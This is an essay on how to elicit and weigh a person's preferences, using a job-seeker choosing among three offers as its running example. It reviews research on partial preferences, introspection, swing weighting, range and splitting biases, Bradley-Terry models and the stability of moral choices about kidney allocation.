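Ten attributes with two levels each would already give 1,024 possible jobs, so researchers usually show people a selection in which the attributes vary independently. They can then estimate the effect of each attribute by regression, which also yields weights. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whether a self-driving car should harm its passengers or pedestrians. The experimenters varied attributes such as who these people were and reported which ones influenced the answers. However, averages over many participants don't show which attributes influence any one of them.

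### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Tests of this kind show what influences a person's choices, but not whether she wants that influence. Similarly, a man who keeps losing at chess may be playing badly or losing on purpose. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, argues that behaviour alone can never establish what someone prefers. He proposes examining people's mental models instead, and ultimately combining the preferences found there into a utility function, a single scoring of possible worlds that an AI system could use.

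Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, in which a person compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores or holds fixed everything else. One example is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". People have only a few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, so in *One-step hypothetical preferences* he imagines short interventions that would bring others to mind, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television. The person has to think about the situation and judge it, but doesn't have to answer.

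Armstrong represents the judgement as a signed number J(x, y). The job-seeker prefers x if the number is positive and y if it is negative, and its size is the strength of the preference. Swapping the situations reverses the sign, so J(y, x) = −J(x, y). Suppose a friend's pay rise makes the job-seeker think about money, and she judges good pay better than poor pay by 2. Then her daughter asks who will collect her from school, which makes the job-seeker judge an early finish better than a late one by 5. If these were her only partial preferences, a job with an early finish and poor pay would rank above one with a late finish and good pay.

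In the full synthesis, an algorithm would also group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds, so that a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in general. It would then put the results on a common scale and add them up according to their weights. The person's preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less biased, would raise or lower the weights of the others. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple imaginary agent and said the exercise suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

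Armstrong acknowledges that nobody could put all the relevant hypotheticals to a person, so an AI system would have to estimate her reactions. It would also need to know what in her brain corresponds to a concept like "rich". Her reactions would often contradict each other, depending on the wording and timing. Questions can even create new preferences, and a questioner with an interest in the result could steer them. Armstrong therefore keeps the interventions short and counts only the reaction she would have to each one if it came first. He also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really want.

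Extending a partial preference to all possible worlds looks especially hard. For example, someone may value positive conscious experiences without knowing how to tell which physical systems have them. When a reader raised this case, Armstrong classed it as a problem about what concepts mean and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

Another reader objected that a person might prefer an apple to an orange today but prefer the orange tomorrow, so the sign would reverse without any swap. Armstrong replied that such preferences depend on circumstances. This is plausible for fruit, but as with stable tastes, adding a condition can explain away any reversal. The weighted sum also depends on the size of J, which Armstrong calls difficult to define and gives no way to measure.

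### What people leave out

All of these methods work better if people know what matters to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school. They then showed the students a master list of 28 objectives, had them tick the relevant ones, and asked which of these their own lists had covered. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them. 71% of these students had failed to list at least one of the five objectives they ranked as most important.

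The students may have flattered themselves by giving high ranks to objectives they had thought of. In a second study, with 70 executive students, the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking, so that people would be less likely to remember which objectives were their own. This time 35% had missed the objective they ranked first.

A third study involved 28 students who were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4. A bogus objective that the researchers had added averaged only 2.9, so the students weren't simply approving whatever they saw. Laziness doesn't explain the first study's results well either. If it did, students with short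 lists should have recognised the most new objectives afterwards, but there was no such pattern.

Bond and colleagues didn't test whether the missed objectives would have changed anyone's choice, and people can easily tick an objective because it sounds sensible. Still, an analyst who relies on a client's first list will probably miss some causes. Keeney advises people to double the length of their list when they think they have finished. He then has them consider real or imaginary options and ask what is good or bad about each.

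### What people get wrong

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes, and that they explain their choices with general theories about what influences people.

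The study shows that people can overlook a cause, but it is weaker evidence against self-reports than it first appears. With four identical pairs, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the one on the right even if position had no effect, and those shoppers would have been right not to mention position. Because the pairs were identical, the shoppers also had no real differences to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that those who use it to discredit introspection are mistaken about what introspection is about. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people can accurately report a cause that is noticeable and plausible, such as a salary, but an item's position on a table does not meet that description.

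Psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a more direct way to catch people explaining choices they had not made. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of genuine choices and found very few differences. So an interviewer can't tell from a fluent, detailed answer whether it is true. But this doesn't show that the explanations of genuine choices were false, and people probably care less about choosing between two faces than between two jobs.

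Asking people for their reasons can also change the preference itself, so an interview may alter what it was meant to measure. In experiments that Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published in 1991, students rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the analysis misled them, because experts are not the authority on what a student enjoys.

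More recent evidence favours self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which participants chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the reports. They found that people often knew how they had chosen, and described it more accurately than informed observers did. The job-seeker's choice is much more like these than like a choice between identical stockings, so her account of her reasons deserves a fair amount of trust, but it should still be tested.

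### Twenty people and a kidney

In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about which features of a patient should count when a hospital allocates a kidney. The participants then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The patients' profiles listed the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

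Several participants cared about waiting time for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient urgently needed a kidney, some took it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some thought it fair to serve those who had waited longest. A table with a single column for waiting time would hide these differences. If someone cares only about urgency, the analyst should score how soon each patient is likely to die without a transplant, which might favour a patient who joined the list last month.

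Half of the participants applied thresholds or other transformations to some features. One participant saw a big difference between a patient with no children and a patient with one, but little difference between one child and two, because losing a parent is terrible in either case. A researcher who tested her by adding a second child could wrongly conclude that dependents don't matter to her.

During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours should not matter, but then began to use them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. In Keeney's terms, he had discovered that he cared about working hours as a means. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Many felt that assigning weights came closest to describing what they did, but when the interviewers asked about the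 weights, they could say only which features counted for more.

The interviews can't establish that these reasons caused the participants' choices. The patients in the first pair differed on only two features, both of which the participant had called relevant, but those in the other two pairs differed on several at once. The researchers took these two pairs from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers between sessions. Participants were divided here too, with 14 of 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 in the other. To test an explanation, the interviewers would have had to change the feature the participant cited and ask again. Twenty interviews also can't show how common each way of reasoning is, but they revealed thresholds and double meanings that a researcher might not have thought to include in a test.

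### Asking and testing together

An analyst can use both methods with the same job-seeker, but should consider the order because analysing reasons may change preferences. She can have the job-seeker choose between imaginary jobs before the interview and between new ones afterwards. If the two sets of choices depend on different attributes of the jobs, the interview may have changed what the job-seeker wants, and the analyst should ask which set the job-seeker stands by.

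Each cause mentioned in the interview leads to a prediction. The job-seeker says she prefers job C to job A because C lets her collect her daughter. If so, she should switch to A when C no longer finishes early. With equal weights, C would drop from 200 points to 100, while A would stay at 170. If she still chooses C, its more interesting work may have been enough by itself, so the analyst makes the work equally interesting in both jobs and tests the finishing time again. If the finishing time doesn't change her choice in any combination, even when it differs greatly between the jobs, collecting her daughter is a reason she gives but not a cause of her preference.

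The analyst should also vary features that the client dismissed or never mentioned, including the order in which the jobs appear. Suppose the job-seeker turns out to favour prestigious employers. When the analyst shows her the choices that reveal this, she may realise that prestige matters to her, and the analyst adds it as another attribute. Or she may be embarrassed by it and want it to have no influence, like the recruiter who discovered her own bias. Prestige is then still a cause of her preferences, but it should get no weight in the ranking, and the analyst can hide the employers' names in later comparisons.

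## How to weigh the causes and compute a ranking

Once an analyst has a list of causes, she needs to know how much each one counts. She can ask the client or infer it from the client's choices. Either way, she needs a rule for combining the causes, usually the additive model.

### What the additive model assumes

The additive model gives an option a the value

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a),

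where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Analysts usually scale the weights so that they add up to 1, which changes the totals but not the ranking.

This formula adds each attribute's contribution separately, so ten more points for pay raise a job's total by the same amount whether the work is interesting or dull. The model therefore fits a person only if her preferences satisfy preferential independence, meaning that when two options have the same levels on some attributes, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those levels are. If she cares about at least three attributes and her preferences are complete and free of cycles, preferential independence also guarantees, given some technical requirements, that there are scores and weights that reproduce her preferences.

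Suppose the job-seeker, given two dull jobs, takes the one with less pay and more free time because dull work exhausts her. Then she compares two interesting jobs with the same pay and free time as the first two, and takes the better-paid one. Within each pair, interest adds the same number to both totals and cancels out, so no single set of weights can reproduce both choices.

Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa developed a multiplicative model for attributes that interact:

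1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Here u is the value of the option, each uᵢ is a score from 0 to 1, each kᵢ is the value of an option perfect on attribute i and worst on all the others, and K measures the interaction. If K is positive, the attributes reinforce each other. For example, with two attributes and k₁ = k₂ = 0.4, a job good on only one is worth 0.4 and a job good on both is worth 1, which is 0.2 more than the sum of the two weights. Someone with these values would rather toss a coin between a job good on both and a job good on neither (average 0.5) than between two jobs that are each good on one (average 0.4). An additive model with equal weights would rate the two gambles equally.

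But the multiplicative model can't help the exhausted job-seeker. The two dull jobs have the same factor for interest, so it cancels out just as it did in the sum. The model changes how people rank gambles, but it still requires preferential independence. The analyst could look for a better attribute instead. The job-seeker may want free time so that she has the energy to enjoy her evenings, and that energy depends on both her hours and how tiring the work is. Scoring the jobs on it may remove the conflict. If it doesn't, the analyst can add a separate term for the combination of free time and interest.

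People's ratings depart from the additive model. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked participants whether they intended to get a new COVID-19 vaccine, and varied its price, risks and effectiveness. An additive model with constant weights fitted their answers worse than a model that singles out whichever attribute has the lowest value. This doesn't necessarily violate preferential independence, because an additive model can rank the vaccines correctly even when the ratings themselves aren't additive.

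### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a common way to get weights. The analyst returns to the first table of jobs, in which free time is still a single attribute, and asks the job-seeker to imagine a job with the worst feature of each offer: C's pay, A's free time and B's dull work. The analyst then asks which one of these she would raise to the best level on offer. She picks pay, and that swing gets 100 points. Compared with it, she rates the swing in free time at 60 and in interest at 40. The ratings add up to 200, so dividing each by 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

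| | Pay × 0.5 | Free time × 0.3 | Interest × 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 | 0 | 14 | 64 |
| Job B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Job C | 0 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The cycle is gone. As with equal weights, A beats B and B beats C, but A now also ranks above C, contrary to her judgement that C is better. Any weights would have removed the cycle, so its absence isn't evidence that she gave the right ratings.

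A's lead over B is fragile. If free time gets more weight while pay and interest keep their ratio of 5 to 2, B overtakes A once the weight of free time exceeds about 0.327. This would happen if the job-seeker rated the swing in free time a little above 68 instead of at 60, and she would probably struggle to say which number is right. A's lead over C is much safer, because A would still beat C even if she rated interest at 200, twice as high as pay.

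### Trade-off questions

Ratings from 0 to 100 are abstract, and some people find it easier to answer questions about concrete trade-offs. Suppose job A pays 60,000 dollars a year, B pays 52,000 and C pays 40,000, which matches their scores. The analyst describes two imaginary jobs with equally interesting work. The first pays 60,000 and has as little free time as A, and the second has as much free time as B. The analyst then asks, "What would the second job have to pay for you to like them equally?"

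If the job-seeker says $48,000, the full swing in free time is worth $12,000 to her. The full swing in pay is $20,000, so free time gets 0.6 times the weight of pay, as it did in the swing ratings. A similar question about interest gives the other ratio, and the two ratios determine the weights because the weights must add up to 1. If she says $46,400 instead, A and B tie.

The answer is an amount of money, so scale compatibility may lead her to give pay too much weight, as it did when people priced gambles. The analyst can check for this by fixing both salaries and asking instead how much free time the second job would need.

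### Weights fitted to choices

The analyst can also infer the weights from choices between jobs, without asking about weights at all. She then needs to allow for error, because people sometimes choose the option they like less. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their values. With additive values, it is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + βₙ(xₙ − yₙ)])),

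where xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores on attribute i. The ratios between the coefficients βᵢ are the ratios between the weights, and the overall size of the coefficients reflects how consistently the person chooses. If all of them double, the ranking stays the same but her choices become more predictable.

Suppose the job-seeker's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ten points of total value correspond to one unit inside the square brackets. She will then choose A over B, which is 4 points behind, about 60% of the time, and A over C, which is 29 points behind, about 95% of the time. On this model, her original choice of C over A was a slip she makes about one time in twenty. If the analyst repeats the question and she keeps choosing C, the weights or the model are wrong.

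To fit the model, a computer searches for the coefficients that make the person's actual choices most probable. The job-seeker's three original answers are useless for this. They form a cycle, so they can't all be right, and the best fit treats every choice as a coin toss. Weights in the ratio 65 to 82 to 80 achieve this by giving all three jobs the same total. The analyst would need many more choices, preferably between imaginary jobs whose attributes vary independently. (AI developers fit reward models to human comparisons with the same formula.)

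Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives a rule of thumb that, in ordinary regression, fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 observations per attribute. Three attributes would therefore need 45 to 60 observations. Choices between two jobs would probably require more, because each choice carries less information than a numerical rating.

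### Using hesitation as evidence

Researchers have tried to get more information from each choice by recording how long it takes. If the job-seeker hesitates for two minutes between A and B but rejects C in five seconds, A and B are probably close in value.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, built this idea into an additive model with Bradley-Terry choices. In the version that worked best, response times follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, where

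log λ = c₁|U(x) − U(y)| + c₂.

U is the total value of an option, c₁ measures how strongly the difference in value affects decision speed, and c₂ allows for people who are generally fast or slow. The average response time is 1/λ, so with a positive c₁ people decide faster when the options differ more in value. The researchers used the same kind of model for the time people spend looking at each attribute.

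Thirty students at a Chinese university compared real mobile phone contracts on six attributes, such as the monthly fee and the amount of data, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each student made 30 choices, and the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing. The best version of the model predicted about 82% of these choices correctly, around 11 percentage points more than a model that used choices alone, but a version that used response times with a different distribution did no better than choices alone.

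The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. The students looked longest at the monthly fee, averaging 4.4 seconds per choice, and Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the fee mattered most to them. But their model also assumes that people look longer at an attribute when the options hardly differ in value on it. So the students may have looked longest at the fee because it mattered a lot to them, or because the two fees were hard to tell apart. The improvement in prediction is encouraging, but it comes from one small group of students and an unimportant purchase.

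### Weights that ignore the range

A weight refers to a particular swing, so it should change when the swing does. Suppose the job-seeker gets a fourth offer, job D, which pays 20,000 dollars and is middling otherwise. She would never take it, but it lowers the bottom of the salary range from 40,000 to 20,000 dollars, so B's score for pay rises from 60 to 80 and C's from 0 to 50. The swing in pay is now twice as large, so she should raise its rating from 100 to 200 and keep the other two at 60 and 40. A then still ranks first. If she instead leaves the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A gets 64 points, B gets 70 and C gets 60, so adding job D moves B ahead of A.

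People do tend to adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured this with an index that equals 1 if people adjust their weights fully to the new range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. The index averaged only 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

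The way the analyst asks about importance makes a big difference. In the experiments in Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account when a question makes them compare changes on different attributes. Someone who just rates the importance of pay is probably thinking of pay in general.

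The error also occurs outside the laboratory. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, from 4.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a 117-million-euro difference in investment costs. He may have meant this, but it seems more likely that he was comparing public acceptance with money in general.

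Monat shows how much this can distort a ranking with an example of three cars. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs 16,100 dollars, a Saturn 16,000 and a Cavalier 15,900. The Accord is the best on everything except price, but scoring each attribute from 0 to 10 gives it a 0 for price and the Cavalier a 10. The Cavalier wins 7 to 3, entirely because of a 200-dollar difference. If the buyer fully adjusts the weights to the range, the Accord wins 8.2 to 1.8. But if the buyer adjusts them only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

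Monat's solution is to fix the ends of each scale using the person's experience instead of the available options. The job-seeker might give a salary of $20,000 a score of 0 and $100,000 a score of 100, and keep these scores whatever offers she gets. She could then use her general sense of importance for the weights, and job D would no longer change how the other jobs rank. But she would have to choose the ends carefully. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that with fixed weights, a different scale can produce a different ranking. The evidence that people have a natural range in mind is also mixed. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.

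### Weights that grow when an attribute is split

The weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Suppose the analyst splits free time into free evenings and free weekends. The job-seeker rated the whole swing in free time at 60, so the ratings for the two parts should add up to 60. If the job-seeker rates them at 35 each, free time counts for 70 altogether and B overtakes A.

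Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988, *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*) found that people give an objective more weight when the analyst spells it out in more detail. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five studies of this splitting bias, and all five found differences between split and unsplit objectives. Some people showed the bias even after researchers had told them to avoid it. Choices between gambles show a related effect. In an online experiment with real payoffs, Guhling and Römeis (2026, *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*) split one possible event in a gamble into two, and the share of people who chose the option favoured by that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points. They split events rather than attributes, so the cause may be different.

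Jacobi and Hobbs suggest in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes and then adjust it too little. If free time were one of three attributes, it would start with a third of the weight, but if it were split in two, its parts would together start with half. This would explain why splitting an attribute usually raises its weight, but Pöyhönen and colleagues found in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) that splitting can also lower it. They think people's ratings mostly reflect the order of importance, and only partly how much more one attribute matters than another.

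*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that group averages can also exaggerate the problem. Suppose half of a group puts nearly all its weight on pay and the other half puts nearly all of it on free time. The average is close to equal weights, although nobody weighs the two equally. Because averages tend towards equal weights, splitting an attribute can raise its average weight without showing how any one person weighed it.

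Marttunen and colleagues looked for such effects in 61 environmental and energy decisions. Most analysts weighted groups of objectives first and then divided each group's weight among its members. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the objectives in the smallest group got more weight on average than those in the largest. So when people weigh the groups first, putting an objective in a large group seems to reduce its weight. But the pattern could also arise because analysts put the most important objectives in small groups and list many minor ones together.

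### Stated weights against fitted weights

Both errors are somewhat smaller in fitted weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted too little to the range with both methods tested, but the bias was smaller when researchers derived the weights by regression than when people stated them as ratios. Weber and colleagues found that splitting also had a somewhat smaller effect on weights derived from overall judgements. This makes sense because someone who judges a whole job sees a particular salary, whereas someone who rates pay may have no particular difference in mind.

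But fitted weights aren't necessarily the true ones, because they reflect whatever influenced the client while she was choosing, including things she would rather ignore, such as an employer's prestige. They also reflect her shortcuts. If she gets tired and stops reading the description of the work, interest will get a low fitted weight even if she cares about it. Stated weights at least let her say what she thinks should count.

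Different ways of asking can also produce different weights. Marttunen and colleagues report that Fischer found trade-off questions gave the most important objective a higher weight than swing weighting or direct ratings did, but that a later experiment found no difference between the three methods. They add that when two methods give different weights, we can't know which set better reflects the person's opinions.

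The analyst can still use a disagreement to ask a better question. Suppose the job-seeker's ratings give free time a weight of 0.3, but her choices suggest 0.4. If the weights on pay and interest keep the same ratio, job A ranks above job B at 0.3 and below it at 0.4. The analyst can show her both calculations and ask which job she would regret turning down. Her answer may not settle the exact weight, but it concerns the decision she has to make.

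### When equal weights are good enough

Given these problems, the analyst might wonder whether to use weights at all. Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few attributes, using four studies. In one, clinical psychologists judged from test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. In two others, students predicted other students' grades. In the last, an admissions committee rated applicants, and the faculty rated them again years later. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcome.

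| | Judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random weights always had the right sign, so higher test scores, for example, never counted against a student. The weights in the last column were estimated from one set of cases and used to predict another.

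Models with weights fitted to judges' predictions were more accurate than the judges, but models with random weights did about as well as the fitted models or better. The judges' particular weights therefore can't explain the improvement, although Dawes and others had said that the model extracts a judge's underlying policy and applies it without lapses. So the improvement isn't evidence that fitting a model to someone's judgments finds stable causes beneath unstable preferences. It came from choosing the right attributes, knowing which direction was better on each, and adding them up consistently. Dawes concludes that people are good at the first two but bad at the third.

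These studies all had an outcome to predict, such as a student's grades. The job-seeker has no such outcome, and if she cares more about pay than about free time, equal weights misrepresent her. But changing the weights often changes the totals very little, and this mathematical reason for Dawes's result applies to her too. In his example, two attributes X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

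This no longer holds if options that are good on one attribute tend to be bad on the other. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two totals drops to 0.5, and at −0.8 it drops to zero. Shortlists are often like this, because people have already thrown out the options that were poor on everything. Among the three jobs, every pair of attributes is negatively correlated. Equal weights may therefore be good enough for cutting a hundred job adverts down to five, but not for choosing among the last three.

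Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. Because the new bullet was better than the standard one on every count, the exact weights didn't matter in that comparison, but they could have affected the choice between the new bullet and other good candidates.

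Equal weights don't avoid the splitting problem either. The experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted one property twice. If the analyst splits the job-seeker's free time into two parts that each score the same as the whole, and gives every attribute a weight of 1, free time counts double. The ranking then changes from A, B, C to B, C, A, as in the earlier calculation.

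Before spending hours refining the weights, the analyst should vary them to see whether the winner changes. For the job-seeker, C comes first only with very different weights, so the analyst can set it aside. The choice between A and B depends mainly on how much pay she would give up for free time, so the analyst should ask her about that trade-off again. A wins if she would need at least 47,000 dollars to take the job with more free time, and B wins if she would take it for 46,000.

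## Whether the causes and their weights stay stable

The job-seeker's weights put job A slightly ahead of job B. If her weights put B ahead next week, the analyst would only have replaced an unstable preference with unstable weights. Researchers have tested how often this happens by asking people the same questions on several days and fitting a new model of their choices each time.

### The same patients on ten days

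In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity and working hours after the transplant. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers analysed data from the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

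For three of these pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. Participants disagreed with each other about the other three pairs, and gave their own usual answer 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry model and worked out each patient's total. In the three divisive pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients' totals were close (the gap between totals correlated with stability at 0.43). Closeness seems to explain the changes better than haste, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one.

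We would expect this from fixed weights and occasional slips. In the earlier example, the job-seeker chose A over B about 60% of the time and A over C about 95% of the time. If the analyst asks her each question twice, the job-seeker will contradict herself about 48% of the time on A and B and about 10% of the time on A and C, even though her weights never change.

To test whether the weights changed between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions of two models of the same person matched for 79.6% of the pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. The comparison is uneven because the same-person models were trained on 60 answers each, while the different-person models were trained on all of each person's sessions. A model trained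 on fewer answers is less accurate, which lowers the same-person figure.

The researchers measured this problem with a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error, always favouring the patient who had waited longer, looking at dependents only if the waiting times were equal, and so on. This participant's session models still agreed on only 88.6% of the pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models would arise even if that person never wavered. The rest may come from changing weights or from slips, which the simulated participant never made.

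### Four hundred people in four groups

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with a similar design. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. This time the patients differed in eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session again had 60 comparisons, with six pairs appearing twice. The features favoured one patient seven to one in the two easiest pairs and split four to four in the two hardest.

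The researchers define response stability as the share of times a person gave his usual answer. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, with higher rates on harder pairs. Someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would depart from his usual answer about 38% of the time, not 50%, because whichever answer came up more often counts as his usual one. A rate of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

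Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes aren't just random noise, because they were more common when a person found the pair difficult, relied on many features or took longer to answer. But the same pattern could appear if people's weights stayed fixed and they made more mistakes in those cases.

To look for changes in the weights, the researchers fitted a model to each session's answers and had two sessions' models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is how often the predictions agree, corrected for chance:

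model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.6. The researchers added up these figures for each person's consecutive sessions, then split the participants at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 |
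| Steady | Unsteady | 49 |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 |

The 55 people whose answers were unsteady but whose fitted models changed little relied on many features in every session. They may have wavered because the options were close, like the job-seeker choosing between A and B. An analyst could still compute a useful ranking from their weights.

The six repeated pairs may have been easier for the 49 people whose answers were steady but whose models were not. A person's weights can change a lot without reversing a choice if one option is far ahead of the other, as job A is of job C.

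The largest group was unstable in both respects, and the importance of the features in their fitted models varied a great deal from session to session. At face value, this counts against the idea that stable causes lie behind unstable choices.

### What sixty answers can show

The group sizes mean less than they seem to. Because the researchers split the participants at the median, about half would count as unsteady on each measure however steady they all were. The two measures also overlap. Of the 60 answers used to fit each session's model, 12 were to the repeated pairs, and careless answers make the fitted weights erratic even if a person's real weights stay the same. The correlation of 0.65 between the measures is therefore unsurprising, and it explains why the groups at the two extremes are so large.

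The number of sessions may also have affected who went into which group. A person's model stability score is a sum of two terms after three sessions and four terms after five, and Keswani and colleagues describe no correction for this. Someone with a stability of 0.6 throughout would total 1.2 after three sessions, while a less steady person with 0.4 throughout would total 1.6 after five. Response stability has a smaller bias in the other direction, because someone answering at random looks slightly steadier over six answers than over ten. The 86 of 404 people who attended only three sessions were therefore more likely to be grouped as having steady answers and unsteady models.

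Sampling error is a bigger problem. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a model with eight attributes would need 120 to 160 observations before fitted weights predict better than equal ones, and each session had 60. Keswani and colleagues report no simulated baseline like the one in the earlier study. The most useful baseline would simulate a participant whose weights stay fixed but who makes mistakes as often as the real participant. If the models fitted to the simulated sessions disagreed with each other as much as the real participant's models did, that disagreement would not be evidence that the real participant's weights had changed.

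The measure the researchers call model shift can't settle the matter either. It adds up the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next, so it can never go down. Suppose the fitted importance of waiting time goes from 0.30 to 0.34, back to 0.30 and up to 0.34 again. The total rises by the same amount each time, although the person is only alternating between two values. In the group that was unsteady in both respects, model shift had a correlation of 0.74 with the session number, but the total would rise over the sessions even if the changes were pure noise. Comparing the first session directly with each later one would be more informative. If the importance only varies randomly around a fixed value, the last session should be no further from the first than the second is, whereas a lasting change in one direction should put it further away.

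Some of the evidence points to real change. Models fitted to two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, and sampling error alone wouldn't produce that pattern. But the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the disagreement.

### Predicting later answers

Keswani and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers. For each person, they trained a neural network on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The network scores patients and turns the scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The error rate for people who were unsteady in both respects was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were steady in both, and 11 points higher than for the two groups that were steady in only one. A second kind of network gave similar results.

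They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers, pooled. It made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Its error rate for people who were unsteady in both respects was 5 points higher than for people who were steady in both, and 8 points higher than for the mixed groups. The researchers think it did slightly worse on the steadiest people than on the mixed groups probably because it had learned from the whole population and not from each individual.

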